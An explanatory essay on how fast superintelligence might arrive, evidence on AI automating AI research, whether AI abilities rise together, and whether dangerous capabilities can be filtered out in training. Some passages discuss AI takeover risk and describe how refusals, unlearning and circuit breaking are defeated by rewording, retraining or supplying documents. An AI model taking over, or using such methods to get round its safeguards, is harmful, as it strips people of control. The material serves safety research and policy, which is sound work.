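People who call superintelligence "fast" may mean that a single system thinks quickly. Running a million copies of a model gets more work done, but no single copy thinks any faster. People may instead mean a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it within months. Or they may mean that AI would soon transform the world outside the laboratory.

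Each kind of speed can exist without the others. A chess engine calculates far faster than a grandmaster, but it never improves itself and changes nothing outside the game. A company might release a much more capable model every month even if each one took a day to answer a question. Something with no intelligence can also have large effects quickly. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers within hours.

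| Kind of speed | What sets the pace | What people fear |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | Chips, and how many steps the system needs | A misbehaving system acts before anyone can stop it |
| Takeoff | How much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next | Developers can't test one model properly before the next arrives, and a short lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage |
| Effects in the world | Experiments, construction, laws and habits | Governments and workers can't adapt in time |

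A speed superintelligence thinks fast by definition, but other very capable systems might not, even on fast chips. A model that writes fifty times as fast as a person but needs a thousand words of reasoning for every word of its answer would take twenty times as long as someone who can write the answer down directly.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument for a fast takeoff is Good's. Laid out as premises, it runs:

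1. People will build a machine that surpasses every human at all intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine will design better machines than people can.
3. Some of those machines will be more intelligent than their designer, and they will do the same in turn.
4. Machine intelligence will therefore rise far beyond the human level.

The third premise does not follow from the second. A machine might be better than people at design and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Even if every generation improves on the last, the gains may shrink. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20.

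The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) tried to close this gap in *The Singularity*. He argues that human-level AI will lead to AI more intelligent than any human, which will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. To rule out shrinking gains, he relies on a proportionality thesis, which holds that the ability to design intelligent systems increases in proportion to intelligence. A machine 10 percent more intelligent than its maker could then build a successor 10 percent more intelligent again, and after 25 rounds intelligence would have grown about elevenfold. In support, he gives the example of Alan Turing, whose mind differed fairly little from an average person's but who helped to invent the computer.

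Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each later step. A thirty-year takeoff would fit his argument, so someone can accept his conclusion and still deny that takeoff will be fast.

He also describes a "speed explosion", in which machines get faster without necessarily getting smarter. Suppose AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they finish the next doubling in one calendar year, the next in six months, and so on:

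2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Faster thinking does not always produce a fast takeoff. If design were the only thing that took time, computers would become infinitely fast within four years. But someone also has to make the chips, and a factory does not work faster just because the designers think faster.

Thorstad rejects the proportionality thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so good ideas get harder to find. As evidence, he cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which found that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that one slow stage can hold up a whole process, that physical limits eventually stop any growth, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains at tasks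 such as chess.

The comparison with Turing is weak evidence against this, because it covers one small step within the human range, while the thesis has to hold over many steps beyond it. But Thorstad's point about ideas does not settle the matter either, because AI could supply far more research effort even as the problems get harder. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the problems.

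### When progress speeds itself up

Economists' growth models reduce that contest to one number. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that developers can get from a given set of chips. If it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. A simple model relates it to research:

E = R^r

- E is software efficiency, set to 1 at the start.
- R is all the research done so far, also set to 1 at the start.
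- r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software means more AI researchers, who produce better software. Each doubling of R needs twice as much new research as the doubling before it, but the AI workforce has meanwhile grown by a factor of 2^r. The time needed therefore changes by a factor of

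2 / 2^r

When r is 1, the rising difficulty and the growing workforce cancel out, and efficiency grows at a constant rate. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

In the table, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

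| r | Second doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | About 510 years |
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 1.7 years |

Chip density doubled about twenty times while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. That implies an r of roughly 5, even though ideas had become much harder to find. Thorstad's objection about performance is harder to answer, because r measures efficiency. Software that is a thousand times as efficient is not necessarily a thousand times as intelligent, and the model gives no estimate of how much more able it would be.

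Estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1. In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), the research group Epoch AI estimated r at about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, with wide uncertainty. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden of the research organisation Forethought put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of about 1.2, and expected it to fall as software approached its limits. They gave about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

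In the table, raising r from 0.7 to 1.2, a change well within Forethought's uncertainty range, shortens the process from 27 years to three.

### Too few chips for the experiments

The most serious objection to these estimates is that research also needs computing power. Testing a new training method means training a model with it. If a laboratory doubles its AI researchers but not its chips, each researcher can run only half as many experiments. In the past, researchers and chips increased together, so anyone estimating r from that period may credit the researchers with progress that came partly from the chips.

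How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with data from four leading AI laboratories. In one version of their model, extra researchers could readily substitute for computing power, but in another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, they could hardly substitute at all. Which result applies depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models.

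AI researchers could reduce the problem by choosing experiments better, stopping failing ones sooner and testing ideas on small models. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size. None of this helps much with discoveries that appear only at full scale.

The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after a computer engineer, which says that the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. Suppose 95 percent of a research process runs 1,000 times faster and the other 5 percent does not change. The speed-up is

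1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 19.6

or about 20 times. Making the fast part infinitely fast would raise this only to exactly 20. A claim that AI thinks a thousand times faster than people is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI research would go.

Even at twenty times the old speed, a year of progress would take less than three weeks, and no existing regulator works at that pace. The slow share may also shrink as people reorganise the work. If only 1 percent stayed at its old speed, the whole process would run about 91 times faster. Bottlenecks are therefore a good reason to doubt that a takeoff would last only a weekend, but a weaker reason to expect it to last decades.

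Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes such a bottleneck inside the company. Claude began writing code faster than people could check it, so human review became the slow step. Staff also came up with far more ideas and projects than they could pursue.

### Research without a self-improving agent

Good pictured a machine that designs its successor, which sounds like a single agent with an interest in its own improvement. Drexler's services, some of which develop other services, could speed up AI research without such an agent. One service might propose changes to a training method, while others write the code, run the tests and compare the results. Developers would then use the best changes to build better versions of these services, so the next round would go faster.

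The growth model supports Drexler here. It doesn't include goals or the number of systems doing the research, so r could be above 1 in a laboratory full of narrow tools. Keeping AI systems narrow and obedient therefore would not by itself keep takeoff slow.

Some of Anthropic's tests resemble Drexler's services. With each new model, the company gives Claude the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The company notes that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it does not measure the speed-up in real training.

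In a more open-ended test, Claude agents studied how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They had to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent over 800 cumulative hours, though the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

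Anthropic considers choosing problems the part of research furthest from automation. In 129 real research sessions, the company found moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments where the human had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions beat the human's only about 20 percent of the time.

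Under Amdahl's law, once AI does 95 percent of the work quickly, the human decisions that make up the other 5 percent limit the overall speed. A company in a race is then tempted to remove those decisions because it would gain a lot. A fast takeoff does not require autonomous agents, but developers who want a fast takeoff have a reason to build them.

### How much AI research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* began regular public reporting on how much of the company's research AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. One Claude model studied how staff did each kind of work, and another rated each kind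 on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

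The change since February is large enough to be informative even if the ratings are somewhat generous, as they may be when Claude models judge Claude's work. But the share of tasks Claude does doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude had finished its 26 percent of the tasks instantly and nothing else had changed, research would have gone only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast.

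Measures of activity can also overstate progress. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and research staff guessed in March that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the real gain. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with the company's figures for code and experiments.

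Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a bottleneck model to explain why. Suppose programming takes up half of a researcher's time, and every result needs programming and other work in fixed proportions. Even if programming took no time, the researcher could produce only twice as many results and twice as much useful code. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests either that people are writing code they would once have skipped or that the proportions are not fixed. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the model.

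There is no agreed way to work out how much overall progress speeds up when staff work faster. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. A model by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project suggests that doubling would require staff to work about eight times as fast, and an estimate by Anthropic implied about forty.

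METR tried to measure progress directly, by how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks working with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, Anthropic's progress without that assistance would have been 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than twice as fast. If so, Anthropic's figure of forty was probably much too high.

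The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the main reasons for METR's conclusion. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the qualification that limited the claim to well-defined tasks.

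Progress can speed up without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024. At that time, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. Progress can therefore become almost twice as fast because people found a better method. A useful new tool can also raise the pace of research once without raising it again.

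METR's doubling came later, after October 2025, and the team is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it. That makes AI assistance a plausible cause, but it does not show whether r is above 1. To determine that, researchers would need to know whether each round of improvement speeds up the next, and how much of the gain would remain if the supply of chips stopped growing.

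### The November 2026 debate

The new evidence led Dwarkesh Patel to abandon his view that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter. Persistence and wide reading should therefore achieve a lot. The analogy is good for generating ideas, but testing a training method may tie up thousands of chips, whereas a computer can check a proof with little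 computation.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel then brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who disagree about takeoff. Erdil said their main difference was over the "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software so quickly on a fixed number of chips that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil put the chance of this within three years at 10 to 20 percent, because he thinks the evidence is too weak to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear soon afterwards.

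Erdil's doubts are not about what AI will be able to do. His median date for full automation is 2040. By the end of 2027, he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both agreed that even the lower probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same evidence with more alarm. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that develops its own successors) less than a year away, though he acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation assumes that the last human tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones, and the results on research judgement give some reason to doubt that.

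### From the laboratory to the world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish four stages, each with its own pace: inventing a method, building products with it, getting people to use those products, and reorganising work around them. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Testing and regulation slow adoption further in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

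Their argument is mainly about AI's effects in the world, so a fast takeoff would not refute it. A laboratory could build a superintelligence in a year while most hospitals kept using the previous year's software. Anthropic accepts much of this. It says that even fully automated AI research would not immediately change how industry or society works, because more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

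People who expect faster change reply that AI spreads more easily than motors. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, points to doctors and lawyers who started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions to approve them. At Anthropic, the share of merged code written by Claude rose from a few percent in early 2025 to more than 80 percent by May 2026. Both examples show fast adoption, but writing software at an AI company is about the easiest case, and doctors can consult chatbots without their hospitals being reorganised.

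A sufficiently capable AI might also do the reorganising. It could learn a firm's habits as a new employee does, so the firm would not have to redesign itself first. Present models are poor at this kind of learning. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) says that this weakness limits their productivity, and calls it naive to think that a model like GPT-6 can already automate all office work. Whether the limit lasts depends partly on takeoff, so a change in how fast AI improves could change how fast its effects arrive.

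Takeover is different because a system could be dangerous before the economy has adopted it. Christiano, who argued in 2014 that AI would probably spread as most technologies do, now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if development does not slow. He thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). Slow adoption by hospitals and factories would offer little protection against such a system, though the system would still need some way to act outside the data centre.

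People also face a problem if technology advances faster while they stay at the same speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. If the number of AI systems doing research keeps growing about 25-fold a year, as recent trends in efficiency and computing power imply, total research effort will rise very steeply once AI contributes as much as people do. The forecast allows for slower progress in fields that need long or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

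To show what this would be like, the paper compresses the century from 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum. In another version, technology advances at its usual rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This version is closer to the real worry, because elections, court cases and human learning would continue at roughly their current pace.

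Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the explosion is the right focus for debates about AI safety. The effects of existing models can already outpace people's responses without an intelligence explosion. In the first weeks of Anthropic's security programme, Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than the people responsible for the software could repair them.

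## Whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from useful ones

Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws helps people who repair software, and it would help people who break into it just as much. Developers' work would be easier if they could build a model that excelled at medicine and mathematics but was very poor at hacking and bioweapons. People who talk about superintelligence usually assume that nobody can build such a model. They treat abilities as a capability bundle, a set that arrives together. This assumption is easy to miss when the definition of superintelligence covers nearly all cognitive tasks.

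### Whether abilities rise together

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single score per person that predicts much of their performance on each test. AI researchers now run the same analysis on models and benchmarks, and report how much of the variance in scores one factor explains. If it explained 100 percent, one number per model would determine all its benchmark scores.

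If every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the largest factor explains a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

Twelve unrelated benchmarks would give one twelfth, or 8 percent. With a correlation of 0.79 they would give 81 percent.

Real models are close to the higher figure. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 versions of frontier models on 12 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.79, and the largest component explained 79 percent of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75 percent for 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90 percent for 19 models and five benchmarks, and notes that the usual figure for human tests is 40 to 60 percent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the lowest estimate, about half,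 using a more varied set of benchmarks with many missing scores.

Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to agree, partly because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, taller children know more words because height and vocabulary both grow with age, but the link nearly disappears among the ten-year-olds. Two studies still found a large general factor after adjusting for models' improvement over time. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the general factor's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Zhu made a similar adjustment to a related measure, which fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the margin of error included no fall at all.

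Epoch AI also found a second, smaller component, which is high for models that are good at operating computers but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on an unseen economic benchmark slightly better than a single index did, explaining 81 percent of the variance instead of 77, though the advantage depended on the statistical method. Krakauer sees signs of specialisation since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, but that part of the analysis is based on only four models.

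The size of the general factor matters less here than its cause. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which the abilities are largely separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Similarly, pupils at expensive schools may do well at both Latin and rowing because the fees cover a Latin teacher and a boat.

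Benchmark scores would look much the same in the contingent world and the deep world. But in the contingent world, a developer could leave out a dangerous ability by not paying for it, whereas in the deep world, leaving it out would weaken the model's other abilities too. Epoch AI takes "Claudiness", its term for the pattern of scores typical of Claude models, as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and exceptional maths did not follow. It considers the money that developers spend on specialised training data for particular industries to be better evidence. But early language models overtook many specialised language systems after learning only to predict text, which is what one would expect in the deep world. The truth is probably a mixture, in which developers get a broad range of abilities at little extra cost but have to pay for exceptional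 performance in particular areas.

### Uneven abilities

According to One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick and his co-authors coined the phrase "jagged frontier" in 2023. They had noticed that people could not use how hard a task seemed to predict whether AI would do it well.

Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* gives examples of AI models' uneven abilities from 2024 and 2025. The best models of 2024 answered about half the questions on a test of PhD-level science, but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, it chose the stock, set prices and chatted with customers. But it passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

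Some of these gaps have since narrowed. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure them. For each task, they take the model's score x, the human average μ and the human standard deviation σ (the typical spread around the average), and compute

z = (x − μ) / σ

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's z values across tasks, with each value limited to the range from −3 to 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. A model that was equally far above humans at every task would score 0, as would one that was equally far below.

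They illustrate the jaggedness index with a maths contest and a set of visual puzzles. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average at maths and 1.02 below it at the puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was above average at both, by 2.29 and 0.47, so its index was only 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to judge either model, but the example shows that jaggedness can shrink while abilities rise.

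Toner expects much of the unevenness in AI's abilities to last. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in maths and programming, and much less well for business strategy or planning a child's summer. Some jobs depend on information that nobody can paste into a model. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants, for example, has to know which university guidance is out of date and who to call for an exception. Other jobs involve opponents who try to trick the system, or require years of hands-on laboratory experience. Toner thinks AI may eventually surpass people at most or all of these things, and wants people to pay more attention to the order in which that happens.

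Results from 2026 fit this fairly well. AI proved famous theorems, whose proofs a computer can check, but in Anthropic's own tests its models were much weaker at choosing what to research.

### How both findings can be true

A strong general factor and severe jaggedness look like rival findings, but they answer different questions. Suppose three models and a typical adult take two tests:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Typical adult |
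|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 40 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Visual puzzles | 10 | 20 | 30 | 90 |

The models' scores rise together, so one factor explains all the differences between them. Yet every model is far better than the adult at maths and far worse at the puzzles. Both can be true because the factor analyses compare AI models with one another, while jaggedness describes how they compare with people. Benchmarks also mostly cover work that someone can score, so the statistics seldom include the jobs on Toner's list.

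Morris and colleagues picture a floor of general ability with spikes rising from it. Companies' safety rules mostly look for the spikes, but Morris and colleagues think a rising floor is a warning too, because complex attacks need reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. Suppose an attack takes five different skills, and a system succeeds at each with probability 0.9. It completes the attack

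0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59 percent of the time. A more jagged system might succeed at four of the skills with probability 0.99 but at the fifth only one time in 20. It would complete the attack less than 5 percent of the time.

A gap like this protects against a system that acts alone, but much less against people who use the system, because they may have the missing skill. If a person takes over the fifth step from the jagged system and succeeds nine times in ten, together they complete the attack 86 percent of the time, more often than the even system does on its own.

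### Profiles in place of one label

If AI systems can have some abilities without others, a single word for advanced AI will cover systems that can do very different things. Toner points out that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was at least a decade away. Toner would rather name milestones, such as fully automated AI research, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful as a rough direction because it is further away.

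*Levels of AGI*, which Morris and others at Google DeepMind published in 2023, describes what a system can do in more detail by rating performance separately from generality. Performance runs from "emerging", about equal to an unskilled person, up to "superhuman", better than everyone. The paper rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. Using two ratings was a clear improvement on one label, though "general" still doesn't show which tasks a general system does badly.

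*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes ten domains, including reasoning, memory and vision, from a leading theory of human mental abilities. It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult, and each domain contributes up to a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 a little under 60, with almost nothing for storing long-term memories. The ten scores are more informative than the total, since 90 percent could mean a slight weakness everywhere or a complete inability to remember. Each domain's score is capped, so the scheme also doesn't measure how far a system exceeds people, which matters most when a system may be dangerously strong in one domain.

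Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence can't be reduced to a single score. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success at achieving goals, but they argue that there are too many kinds of goals and environments to weight them without being arbitrary. Equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman insight with errors few people would make. For example, an image classifier may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle because it responds to features of the picture that humans can't see. On their view, such an error doesn't prove that a system has low general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans do. Nor does a high score on an IQ test prove that a system can do much else.

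Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale is strongest for systems with different strengths. It is weaker against the concept of superintelligence, because a system that beats every human at every task comes out ahead however we weight the tasks. If the definition says "nearly every task", it is still somewhat arbitrary, since someone has to decide which exceptions are unimportant. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that such a system is the most likely outcome, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as our minds work differently from AI.

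Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human intelligence is not general. They say that Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, is bad at chess by any standard except the human one, and that we consider ourselves general because we can't perceive our blind spots. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little time, memory or data.

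They expect specialised AI systems to outperform general ones. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem gives problems with no pattern the same weight as useful ones, so it is weak evidence about real work, where learning grammar or arithmetic helps with many jobs. Their example of AlphaFold is better evidence. They also observe that some general models already send each query to a specialised part of the network.

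Specialisation would make it easier to separate dangerous capabilities from useful ones. But the "superhuman adaptable intelligence" that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend is a system that can quickly learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do. Such a system could also learn dangerous tasks quickly, so a current lack of dangerous capabilities would give little protection.

The schemes differ most over a case like a model that proves new theorems but forgets every conversation:

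| Scheme | How it would describe the model |
|---|---|
| *Levels of AGI* | Superhuman at mathematics; a lower level for general ability |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Full marks for mathematics, none for storing memories, and a total |
| Strange intelligence | A list of strengths and weaknesses, with no total |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | How quickly it can learn a new job |

For judging danger, a plain list of strengths and weaknesses is the most useful, provided that it includes the speed of learning.

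### Leaving a capability out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict text. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests, but this hides its harmful capabilities without removing them. Users can often get around the refusals with clever wording, and anyone who can download the model can train the refusals away.

Unlearning is a more ambitious fix, in which developers train a model after pretraining to fail on a chosen topic while keeping its other skills. One of the strongest methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal signals whenever the topic comes up. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that a few steps of further training are enough to defeat current unlearning methods. They conclude that once a model has a capability, it is extremely hard to remove. Later training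 seems mostly to suppress the old abilities rather than erase them.

The alternative is to keep the model from learning the topic. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. They used another AI model to list technical terms from about 24,000 relevant papers, then searched the training text for documents with at least two of those terms. Their stricter filter removed all of these, about 8 percent of the training documents. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier that could keep harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

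O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology with possible military uses. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the published version of the test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format, where the model rated each answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did about as well as guessing. They did not do noticeably worse in other subjects.

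O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied later in training. Ordinary training on encyclopedia articles quickly disabled circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Teaching the models false biology to strengthen the protection failed, and often raised their exam scores.

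Language models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2, an early model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They targeted medicine as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. A filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. The token-filtered model did about as well as chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

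Filtering also worked better on larger models, at least up to this size. This is encouraging, because a more capable model might have been better at working out the missing information from related subjects. However, a superintelligence could do its own research, which none of these models could.

Besides filtering the training text, developers can actively suppress a capability during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did both, periodically adjusting the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone did.

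*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines the question in models that learn from proteins instead of ordinary text, and measures how much computing power it takes to restore what filtering removed. It also mentions an alternative to filtering that produces one model with the dangerous capability, perhaps for trusted users, and another without it.

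The oldest way to leave capabilities out is to build a narrow system. AlphaFold, a protein model, can't write a threatening letter because nobody trained it to write. Microsoft's plan for a medical superintelligence relies on the same idea. But narrowness doesn't help when the skill itself is dangerous, as it may be for a model that designs proteins or viruses. A general agent can also use narrow systems as tools, and the combination has the abilities of both.

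### How long the gaps last

O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the filtered capability by training the model for 17 hours on two advanced chips, and failed. That is much more training than earlier researchers had tried, but little for a government or a well-funded company. Filtering therefore makes a capability more expensive to obtain. It stops casual users of a downloaded model, but a determined group could pay for more training.

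An easier way around the filter is to give the model the missing documents. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers, each easy to answer from the paper's summary. The filtered models answered them well when they had the summary. Circuit breaking helped defend against this by interfering with the model's use of the supplied text, but no defence held when the researchers combined further training with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right papers could also read them without AI. But using a paper is harder than reading it, and a superhuman assistant might be most valuable for helping people use it.

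Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a general defence of withholding knowledge. He splits what a system can bring about into intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C), which is the range of actions open to it. Each runs from 0 to 1, and they combine as

IKC + KC + C

The first term is what the system achieves by discovering things, the second is what it does by following known procedures, and the third is what it can do without understanding. With all three at their maximum, the total is 3. Removing intelligence lowers it to 2, removing knowledge lowers it to 1, and removing control lowers it to 0. Luuk concludes that governments should restrict control and knowledge before intelligence. This ranking follows from how he wrote the formula, so it illustrates his view without confirming it.

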